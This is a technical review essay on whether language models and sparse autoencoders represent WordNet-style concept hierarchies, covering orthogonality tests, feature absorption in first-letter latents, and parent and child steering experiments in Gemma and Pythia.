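Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links word senses by "is a" relations, and used 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They worked mainly with Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each in 2,048 dimensions, and repeated the noun analysis in LLaMA-3-8B. For each category, they collected the single-token words below it. They then used a form of linear discriminant analysis to estimate a direction along which those words have a high average and little spread.

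They first checked that such directions exist. They estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and projected the held-out words onto it, with the projection scaled so that a member should score 1 and any other word 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts. The pattern was the same for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

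They also report an intervention in which they added the direction for a contrast between two parent categories and computed the change in the logit difference between pairs of words. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Child contrast | Effect on child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 (1.17) | mammal → reptile | −0.06 (1.22) |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 (1.11) | crystal → food | 0.38 (1.54) |
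| scientist → contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | athlete → player | −0.15 (1.14) |

On average, the parent edit changes the parent contrast and barely changes the child contrast, which matches the first of the four predictions for a network that uses its hierarchy. But the odds between individual words do change. A shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds between one mammal and one reptile by about 3.4. The small average effect on the child contrast is also partly due to the method, because the estimator favours directions along which animal words differ little, and the directions were estimated from all the words, including the ones then scored.

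The experiment ran no text through the model. The change in a logit difference is ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which requires only the unembedding matrix, as do the existence check and the cosines. A second network with the same unembedding matrix but entirely different earlier layers would therefore give the same numbers. The results establish what a final-layer edit along ℓ_animal would do to the logits, but not whether the network ever varies that component separately when it processes text.

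### Right angles without meaning

The right angles might come from whitening and the high dimension of the space rather than from anything the model learned. The online post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in a space with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The post reports similar results for nonsense categories (one contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and for an untrained unembedding matrix.

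In a reply to the post, Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and described the ones added since. One baseline replaces the true parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this control as weak. If the child vector c and the random parent p are perpendicular, then (c − p)·p = −‖p‖². If they also have equal length, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71, so unrelated vectors give a value far from zero.

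Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words is more informative. The right angles remained even though the categories had lost their meaning. Park and colleagues explain this by set inclusion. Suppose the child category is {dog, sandwich, running}, the parent adds {France, scientist, diamond}, the six token vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length one, and each category vector is the average of its tokens. The parent has weight 1/6 on all six tokens. Child minus parent has weight 1/6 on the first three and −1/6 on the others, so its dot product with the parent is 3/36 − 3/36 = 0. More generally, if the children divide up all of a parent's words, the dot products of the child-minus-parent differences with the parent have a size-weighted average of zero for any token vectors, so with average vectors only the scatter around zero can be informative.

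Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of around −0.2, while the original ones stayed close to zero. Sampling alone produces about −0.2, since the expected value is −0.24 for perpendicular tokens and a child with half of its parent's words. The original vectors do not show this effect because real animal words share a component that any large sample of them recovers. The result therefore shows that the geometry is not entirely an artefact of whitening and high dimension, and that the unembedding matrix groups words by meaning in a way that fits WordNet.

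It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond single-token words and the unembedding layer. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) applied the same estimator to mathematical structures, whose names often span several tokens, using vectors obtained from texts about them. For these concepts, the parent vector was not perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors.

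### The same geometry from word counts

Words also resemble each other in the company they keep. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that this is enough to produce a hierarchical geometry, without any assumption about what the directions do. They measure how often words i and j appear near each other, compared with chance:

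M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that the two words appear together within a 16-word window, with closer pairs weighted more heavily. P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word alone. M is 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often. In Wikipedia, M falls with the number of WordNet steps d between the words, roughly as 1.967e^(−1.235d). That gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

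These counts largely determine the vectors of word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from neighbouring words. The principal components of the vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, and the eigenvalues give the variance along them. Nava and Wyart prove that the first components separate the large branches of a regular tree, and later ones separate smaller branches within them, if M is positive and depends only on distance in the tree, decreasing as that distance grows.

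For a tree in which *organism* divides into *plant* (*flower*, *tree*) and *animal* (*bird*, *fish*), the fitted curve gives these leading components:

| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | bird from fish, and flower from tree | 1.80 each |

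The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones because each side contains several related words, whose excess co-occurrences add up. Components 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of them within their plane is equally valid. An analysis that treats the third component as the "bird or fish" direction may therefore be using a mixture that also separates flowers from trees.

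To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled binary WordNet subtrees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root categories, and measured how well the leading components matched the predicted ones. They first used word2vec-style vectors computed directly from the Wikipedia counts, then Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction considerably better than shuffled baselines, even when the words were shuffled only within a subtree. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B also beat the shuffled baselines, but their match was much weaker.

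They then ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors derived from the fitted curve. Differences between child and parent were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, though with more scatter than in Gemma, and random parents again gave cosines far from zero. The curve takes WordNet distance as its input, so these vectors already contain the hierarchy. The test therefore shows only that similarity falling with distance in the tree is sufficient to produce the right angles. The Wikipedia counts and the subtree comparison link this result to real text.

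### From geometry to use, and back

Word2vec has no later layers that could use its vectors, yet the components of those vectors divide WordNet from coarse to fine much as Gemma's do. Finding this arrangement in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model computes with a hierarchy. This argument requires only that the geometry can arise without hierarchical use, so it holds even if co-occurrence is not the actual cause in Gemma. Nava and Wyart have not proved that it is, since their theory covers word2vec and not the training of transformers. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a related explanation that traces concept directions in general to next-token prediction and gradient descent, and they reproduce these directions in simulations.

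A statistical origin also does not show that a component is unused. A language model learns its components from the statistics of text, including those its later layers rely on. Networks A and B could both have learned their shared fruit component from the words that tend to appear near fruit words, even though only A uses it.

In Gangloff's experiments with mathematical concepts, simple word statistics reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy at least as well as the model's concept vectors did. Once Gangloff removed the part of the vectors that word statistics explain, the vectors no longer reflected that closeness. The vectors still had a weak effect on the model's output. In texts about a child concept, adding the parent's vector in a middle layer raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.69 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.43. However,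 a second model that compared the texts did not rate them as more about the parent after the addition. A classifier trained on the activations could also tell whether an object was an instance of a structure, such as a group, while the same classifier failed on word statistics. The activations therefore contain some hierarchical information that these word statistics lack.

Testing whether the network uses the hierarchy requires edits to earlier activations, so that later layers can respond. Logits are linear in the final activation, so parent and child edits cannot interact there, and more experiments on the output layer would not settle the question. The edits should also work for entities whose names span several tokens, as in the tests by Sakata and colleagues.

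## First-letter features: when a child latent carries the parent's information

Spelling provides a feature hierarchy with unambiguous labels. The word "short" always begins with S, so *starts with S* is a strict parent of *short* and of every other word that begins with S. Chanin and colleagues used first letters to study absorption by editing earlier activations in Gemma-2-2B.

### The spelling task

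Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues took the residual stream activation at the word "dog" and scored the model's answer by

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (mean logit of the other 25 letters)

Linear probes trained to predict the first letter on 80% of the words serve as the reference for whether an activation encodes that letter, even where no SAE latent fires for it. All tests use the remaining 20% of the words.

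The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For every letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe, and usually one or two latents were much closer than the rest. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. When an SAE had few active latents per token, its letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words starting with the letter. Letter latents in SAEs with many active latents fired on more of those words, but also on wrong ones.

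Editing these latents can change the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for the true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random new letter to its average activation on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7–9, this shifted much of the probability from the true letter to the new one on average. The edit changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the unaffected words, but they did not check whether the letter latents were inactive on those words.

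### The latent for "short"

In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are on S words with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

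The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues then zeroed each latent in turn on "short", keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on the score m, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. This alone does not show which information in latent 1085 matters, because the network might compute the letter from the word's identity, which the latent also carries. To test this, they projected the probe direction out of latent 1085's decoder direction and ablated only what remained, and the large effect disappeared.

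The second ablation is a good control for the size of the edit. Because the cosine is only 0.12, the remainder keeps over 99% of the original vector's length, so the two edits are almost equally large. Nearly all of the effect on the letter comes from the small component along the probe.

If we treat the probe direction as the parent direction, the remainder is the child residual. For this word, removing the child residual leaves the shared output roughly unchanged, which matches half of the second prediction for a network that uses its hierarchy. The other half is untested because the score m covers only letters. Nobody measured whether the residual affects outputs that distinguish "short" from "small", or whether removing the letter direction leaves those outputs unchanged. Chanin and colleagues also present the projection for only one word in one SAE.

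### Why sparsity favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let f₁ be the parent direction and f₂ the child residual, perpendicular and both of length one. The activation h is f₁ when only the parent is present and f₁ + f₂ when the child is present too. Consider a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

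| Latent | Strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | z₁ = max(0, (f₁ − δf₂)·h) | f₁ |
| Child | z₂ = max(0, f₂·h) | f₂ + δf₁ |

On a parent-only input, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both features are present, z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, which gives

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes these SAEs. Let p₁₀ be the probability of a parent-only input and p₁₁ the probability of parent and child together. The average sum of the two strengths is

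p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

The penalty falls as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where the child latent's direction is the sum f₁ + f₂. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₁₁ = 0.05. Full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it takes on parent content, while many SAEs fix that length at one. The child latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to make up the difference. The total strength on a child input still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. SAEs that cap the number of active latents have a similar incentive, because full absorption frees a place for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy SAE of this kind as well. (The sparsity threshold of Zhang and colleagues concerns a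 different trade-off, in which several children are active at once and a single shared direction replaces them.)

At δ = 1 the two latents never fire together:

| | Parent-only input, f₁ | Parent and child, f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the parent latent | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of the child latent | 0 | 1 |

The parent latent now detects "starts with S, except *short*". Its decoder direction and its response to parent-only words are still exactly right, so its failure to fire on *short* is hard to notice from a sample of texts on which the latent fires.

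Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in the toy data, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength one, and the child latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent content. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire. In another run, the child appeared without its parent in 5% of cases, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Zeroing the parent latent would therefore remove none, about a fifth, or two thirds of the parent content, depending on details of the training data.

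### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to exclude harmless splitting. One SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, for example, and together these cover the letter well. The procedure therefore adds latents to a letter's set as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. It then collects the words on which every latent in the set is silent although the probe is correct, up to 200 per letter, and estimates the effect of zeroing each latent on them from gradients. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

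- its cosine with the probe is above 0.025;
- its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The cosine threshold is lenient. Roughly one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Chanin and colleagues use it mainly to avoid running compute-intensive ablations on clearly irrelevant latents. The result depends mostly on the second condition, and they consider any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 about equally good.

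They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. On the first-letter task, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard type of SAE with 40 active latents per token, compared with 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained hierarchically.

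These rates probably understate the problem, because the metric misses words where two latents share the parent content or where the parent latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because by about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, attention has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Editing the word's activation after that has little effect, even if the network relied heavily on the letter earlier. Researchers who test a parent direction should first find the layers at which its information leaves the edited position. Otherwise, a late edit will look like evidence that the network does not use the feature.

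Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, adapted the metric to work at all layers and to count partial and shared absorption. Their version replaces ablation with a calculation. If latent l has strength z_l and decoder direction d_l, and p is the probe direction, the latent's share of the letter information is

z_l(d_l·p) / (h·p)

This metric is quick to compute and suits comparing SAEs, but it doesn't involve any later layer, so networks A and B from the fruit example would get the same score. It locates the letter direction within the dictionary, while the original metric also requires the model's answer to change when the absorbing latent is removed.

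A parent latent can also fail to fire when there is no absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the measurement and again found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in some very sparse SAEs, with fewer than about 50 active latents per token, the letter latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's words and no other latent absorbed the rest. These SAEs have no latent for the letter. The information is presumably in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over many latents, so zeroing any one latent would miss it.

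### Zeroing a latent or projecting out a direction

As in the fruit example, zeroing a parent latent can have no effect because a child latent carries the parent's content. Zeroing the child latent can also mislead. Suppose the word "short" has activation h = f₁ + f₂ and absorption is full, so the parent latent is inactive and the child latent's direction is f₁ + f₂. Suppose also that one reader computes f₁·h to name the first letter, and another computes f₂·h to predict something specific to the word.

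| Edit on "short" | Letter reader, f₁·h | Word reader, f₂·h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Parent latent set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Child latent set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ projected out of the activation | 0 | 1 |
| Only the child residual removed | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows, which edit the parent direction and the child residual separately, show that the network has a general way of reading first letters. From the third row alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has none and looks up the spelling of "short" from the word itself.

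Averaging over many words hides the problem. If the SAE fully absorbs half of the S words, zeroing the parent latent has half the average effect it would have without absorption, even though the letter reader treats all the words alike. It would be more informative to report the effect separately for words on which the parent latent fires and words on which it does not.

Projecting out a probe direction has its own risks, because a probe finds a direction that classifies words well, and the network may read a somewhat different one. Suppose the probe direction is p = 0.8f₁ + 0.6q, where q is unrelated to the letter and perpendicular to f₁. Projecting p out of f₁ leaves

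f₁ − 0.8p = 0.36f₁ − 0.48q

Over a third of the letter signal survives the edit, so the effect looks too small. The edit also introduces a negative amount of q, which may change outputs unrelated to spelling.

The experiment on "short" limits these errors by combining the two methods. The first ablation showed that latent 1085 matters on this word, and the projection then changed only that latent's contribution instead of the whole activation. The letter effect disappeared, which would be unlikely if the probe were badly misaligned with the direction the network uses. A systematic version would repeat both steps for many absorbed words and also score word-specific outputs.

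### Parents that return in larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that parent latents lost to absorption as SAEs widen come back as dictionaries grow further. The theory assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A version of the theorem covers parent and child features.

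The theory was tested on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on vectors from 90 million texts. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the decoder directions had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. The tests of hierarchy used word prefixes, places and biological species. The best-matching latents identified the categories most accurately in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, at every level of all three hierarchies.

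The clearest case of a returning parent again involves spelling. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of inputs with that prefix that activate the latent for the prefix "a" in SAEs trained on the Gemini embeddings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 131,072 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

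The SAE with 2,048 latents has latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" but none for their parent, "a". Their decoder directions contain the parent's direction instead. Measured against the directions in the largest SAE, the "ab" latent is a mixture of 0.85 of the "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by how many latents an SAE has for a family such as *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. With one latent, the best choice is a direction for the whole family. With two, the best choice is one latent for *pet* plus *dog* and another for *pet* plus *cat*, so neither fires on all pets. With three, the SAE can represent the parent and both children separately.

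However, size may not be the main cause. The SAEs with up to 4,096 latents could use only 32 at a time, while the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mostly result from too tight a limit on active latents, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. The two studies' results on size are harder to reconcile, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at 65,000 latents than at 16,000. Both sizes may fall in the middle range where parents are missing, but the studies also used different kinds of models.

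The theory also assumes that a child feature can sometimes be stronger than its parent, which rules out perfect absorption. Suppose the child has strength 1.2 and the parent 1. A child latent with direction f₁ + f₂ then adds 1.2f₁, and the parent latent would have to fire at −0.2 to correct the excess, but its activation cannot be negative. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the two strengths are always equal, so there is no excess to correct.

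Even a parent latent that fires on the right inputs can give misleading ablation results. The hierarchical theorem guarantees that the latents recover when each feature is active, but not its direction. For example, the child latent's direction may be f₂ − 0.5f₁, with the parent latent firing more strongly to compensate. Zeroing the child latent would then increase the amount of the parent feature in the activation, and zeroing the parent latent would remove more of that feature than the original activation contained.

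All of this evidence comes from activations. Peng and colleagues used them to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from their largest Gemini SAE, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. They leave the residual streams of language models to future work. An embedding is its model's final output, so there is no later layer in which to measure the effect of an edit. All three rows of the prefix table use the same embedding model and differ only in the SAE, so the weak "a" latent at 2,048 is no evidence that the model lacks an "a" feature. The latent's recovery at 131,072 also provides no evidence that any computation uses the feature.

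## WordNet families in Pythia: parent and child directions with equal effects

Zhang and colleagues injected parent and child directions about halfway through Pythia-160m, so that its later layers could respond, and compared the effects on the output. Most of their paper is about the earlier question of when a dictionary should represent a family by one shared direction and when by a separate direction for each child.

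### The price of a shared direction

The fruit example gave the two coding costs, λk for k child latents and λ + α²k for a single latent along v. The error term α²k comes from the sum of the k active child directions:

x = kv + α(r_1 + … + r_k)

The best strength for the single latent is v·x = k. That leaves out α(r_1 + … + r_k), which has squared length α²k because the residuals are perpendicular and of length one. The shared direction is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, or

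λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

At α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, child latents gave a lower loss than the shared latent for a list of two fruits. For three fruits, the shared latent gives the lower loss, 1.15 compared with 1.2 for child latents. For one fruit, the loss is λ with a child latent and λ + α² with the shared latent, so the shared latent is worse at any penalty λ.

Zhang and colleagues call the switch to a shared latent "parent absorption". This is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues first described, where the child latent stays active and the parent latent does not fire.

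The derivation does not involve any later layer, so networks A and B from the fruit example have the same threshold. The threshold even depends on the type of SAE. If training has already fixed one latent along v, as it may in a Matryoshka SAE, the only remaining choice is whether to add λ to the loss for each residual in order to remove α². The threshold is then α², whatever k is.

The formula describes the objective well. Zhang and colleagues computed both costs on artificial activations for 30 combinations of family size and α², and the switch always occurred within 5.3% of the predicted penalty. That check is close to arithmetic, since it compares the same two codes as the proof. Trained SAEs are a harder test. In 12 of 16 cases, they matched the predicted switch to within one step of the number of active latents. All four misses were in families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent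 alongside child residuals.

Another argument also traces missing hierarchies to the objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet when the penalty is on the total strength of the latents. Consider latents for *dog* and *labrador*, with the labrador latent's strength rescaled so that its average is 0 and its inactive value is −1. The negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie in the range that the labrador strength covers while the dog latent is inactive. The labrador latent is always inactive when the dog latent is, so this range is the single point −1 and the cosine must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain the pair unless the two directions are identical. Splitting *dog* into breeds, or silencing the dog latent on labradors, removes the conflict.

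Dorrell tested the condition on about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. There were no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to be hierarchical. The same two latents can therefore form a parent–child pair on one corpus but not on another, with no change in the network.

### A preregistered test that failed

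To test the threshold on a real model, Zhang and colleagues took noun categories from WordNet, each with four to ten children that are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Fixed exclusion rules reduced 80 categories to 50. They used a public SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 6, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token.

They registered their first measure in advance. Each prompt contained one child, and they recorded which latent was strongest on it. A family's score was the share of its prompts on which its most common strongest latent was the strongest, so a family represented by one shared latent would score 1. They estimated each family's threshold as α²K/(K − 1), where K is the number of children in the family. Families with low thresholds should switch to a shared latent more easily and score higher. The test required a rank correlation between threshold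 and score of −0.6 or lower, and anything above −0.3 counted as a failure.

The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% interval from +0.13 to +0.62.

Family size accounts for much of this correlation. If every child had a different strongest latent, the most common latent would still be strongest on a quarter of the prompts in a family of four, but only a tenth in a family of ten. The estimated threshold is also higher in small families, because K/(K − 1) is 1.33 for four children and 1.11 for ten. Both quantities therefore fall as families grow, which produces a positive correlation even without a hierarchy. Controlling for K lowered the correlation to +0.14.

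A replication that instead used the output of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) gave correlations of +0.12 in Pythia-160m and +0.49 in the larger Pythia-410m. Zhang and colleagues write that controlling for the confound K changed these correlations by at most 0.05 and also that it eliminated the signal. Both cannot be true of the +0.49 correlation, which would still be at least +0.44 after a change that small.

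The measure also matched the theorem poorly, because the formula depends on k, the number of children active at once, and each prompt contained only one child. At k = 1, the shared latent has no advantage at any penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using K in place of k was a modelling choice, and they leave open whether the measure or the theory failed.

### The structural correlations

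They then used the 50 families to develop a second measure, based on the dictionary's directions instead of on which latent wins. For each family they computed

gap = (parent score) − (average child score)

Each score is the similarity between a direction estimated from the model's activations and the SAE's decoder directions. A large gap means that the SAE captures the family's shared direction better than it captures the children. The predicted correlation is again negative, so families with higher thresholds should have smaller gaps. All correlations control for K.

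The family direction is the average of the children's activations at layer 6 and the first principal component of those activations at layer 11. Zhang and colleagues chose these definitions because they worked on the 50 discovery families, so the discovery correlations are biased towards success. To correct for this, they froze the whole procedure and applied it to 80 new families that shared no parent category or word with the first 50. Their filters kept 75 of the new families at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11.

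| Layer and family direction | Discovery families | Holdout families |
|---|---|---|
| 6, average | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11, first principal component | −0.933 | −0.914 |

The correlations barely weakened on the new families. The discovery correlations come with intervals (−0.816 to −0.448 at layer 6, −0.955 to −0.875 at layer 11), but the holdout correlations do not. A standard approximation for 75 independent families would put the layer-6 holdout correlation between roughly −0.4 and −0.7.

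The main control built false families by swapping in children from other families, keeping family size the same where possible. None of 500 such shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles). The average direction, an alternative to the chosen version, did no better than the shuffled families at layer 11 (p = 0.108), which shows that the control can reject a statistic. The shuffles did not match the words jointly on frequency, depth in WordNet and similarity of spelling, so one of these could still contribute to the correlation.

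With K controlled, the estimated thresholds vary mainly with α², the amount by which siblings differ. The finding is therefore that families with more similar members have a relatively stronger parent direction in the dictionary. This regularity is real, and given the shuffles, an arbitrary group of nouns is unlikely to show it.

It is less clear whether the result depends on what the SAE learned, because the control changes the words but uses the same dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions or firing patterns were tied to random values. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 for interpretability (normal SAEs scored 0.90) and 0.73 for editing facts in the model (normal SAEs scored 0.72). Running the family test on such a dictionary would show how much of the −0.605 comes from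 the activations alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to connect the theory's k to the real SAE by combining stored activations for one to four children and passing the result through the SAE's encoder. The response along the parent direction rose almost steadily with k, with a rank correlation of 0.963 at layer 6. In their model this rise is guaranteed, because the sum of k children contains kv, where v is the parent direction. Like other re-encoding checks, the experiment provides no evidence about whether the network's computation uses the hierarchy.

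### Injecting the directions at layer 6

The intervention involves the later layers. The outcome is the change in the logit margin of the family's true parent category, such as *fruit* for apples. The table gives the median change at strength 1.0.

| Edit at layer 6 | Median change in parent margin |
|---|---|
| Parent direction added | +0.0523 |
| Child direction added | +0.0523 |
| Parent direction added with its sign flipped | −0.0474 |
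| Random direction added | −0.0003 |
| Random perpendicular direction added | −0.0009 |
| Parent direction ablated | −0.0086 |

Flipping the sign reverses the effect and leaves it about nine tenths as large, so the response is close to linear over this range. The random directions have almost no median effect. These controls show that the family's directions push the output towards the right category, which arbitrary changes to the same layer would not do consistently.

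The random-direction controls are weaker as evidence about the size of the effects. A random direction raises a given margin about as often as it lowers it, so the median would be near zero even if single random injections had large effects. Comparing absolute changes would show whether they do. The table also lacks the harder control, an injection from a false family.

The effect is small, since a change of 0.0523 raises the odds by only about 5%. Zhang and colleagues do not give the units of "strength 1.0" or state which alternatives the margin compares the parent with, so the figure cannot be compared with how strongly the direction appears in ordinary text. Part of the effect may come from the injected vector reaching the output layer directly through the residual stream, and that part could be estimated from the unembedding matrix alone. If it accounted for most of the 0.0523, the direction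 would be changing the logit mostly without being used by the layers in between.

### Why the equal medians do not identify a parent

The median effects of the parent and child directions agree to four decimal places, though one might expect the parent direction to work better if the network read *fruit* from a separate parent component. The three readers of the "fruit" logit from the fruit example can show what is compatible with this agreement, with α = 1 and every injected direction scaled to length one.

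| Direction added | Reads only v | Reads whole child directions | Reads only residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, v | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Child, apple | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Apple residual | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The child injection has the same effect on all three readers. The parent injection rules out the third reader, provided that the injected direction is close to v. Nearly equal effects best fit the second reader, which does not treat parent and child as separate variables. The intervention in the last row would distinguish the first two readers, but the experiment did not include it.

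A simpler possibility is that the two injected directions were almost the same vector. If the network reads only v and both directions have length one, medians this close would require α below about 0.06, or a cosine above 0.998. If the child direction was instead added without being scaled to length one, α could have any value. The same decoder direction might also have been the best match for both parent and child in many families. Zhang and colleagues report neither how they built the injected child direction nor its cosine with the parent direction, so the published results cannot distinguish these explanations.

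Equal medians do not imply equal effects within families. If three families had parent effects of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 and child effects of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01, respectively, both medians would be 0.05, but the parent and child effects would differ by 0.08 in two of the families. The paper reports no family-level intervals for the interventions, and the table does not show how many families moved in the expected direction. It would be more useful to report the difference between parent and child effects in each family, with an interval across families.

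The experiment also measures only the effect on the parent category, not on any contrast between siblings, such as the logit of "apple" minus that of "banana". It can therefore support only half of the first prediction, namely that a parent direction moves what the family shares.

Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the effect to a "family-aligned subspace" rather than to a unique parent latent, and they call for orthogonalised edits and family-level intervals. The restriction is right, though "subspace" may still be too broad, because if the parent and child directions nearly coincide, the experiment tested only a single line within it. They also say their theory makes its prediction at the level of the family subspace. But the theory predicts which dictionary minimises its objective, and a shift in a logit neither confirms nor contradicts that.

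Other work supports their caution about naming one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors for five traits in two models and found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could change behaviour equally well. A vector's effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that the concept lies along that vector.

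### The small effect of removal

Ablating the parent direction lowered the margin by 0.0086, about a sixth of the increase from adding it. The network may still use the direction, because the prompts may have contained little of it to remove. If the response is linear at 0.0523 per unit, removing 0.16 units would produce this drop, so the injection and ablation results would agree if the prompts contained about that much. Measuring the amount removed on each prompt would test this.

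Removal can also understate a direction's role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes later neurons that oppose an earlier component even in the intact network. Deleting the component also removes that opposition, so the output falls by less than the component contributed. However, the 0.0086 effect may be no larger than the effect of removing any vector of that size. The table has random controls for injection but none for ablation, so it doesn't rule this out.

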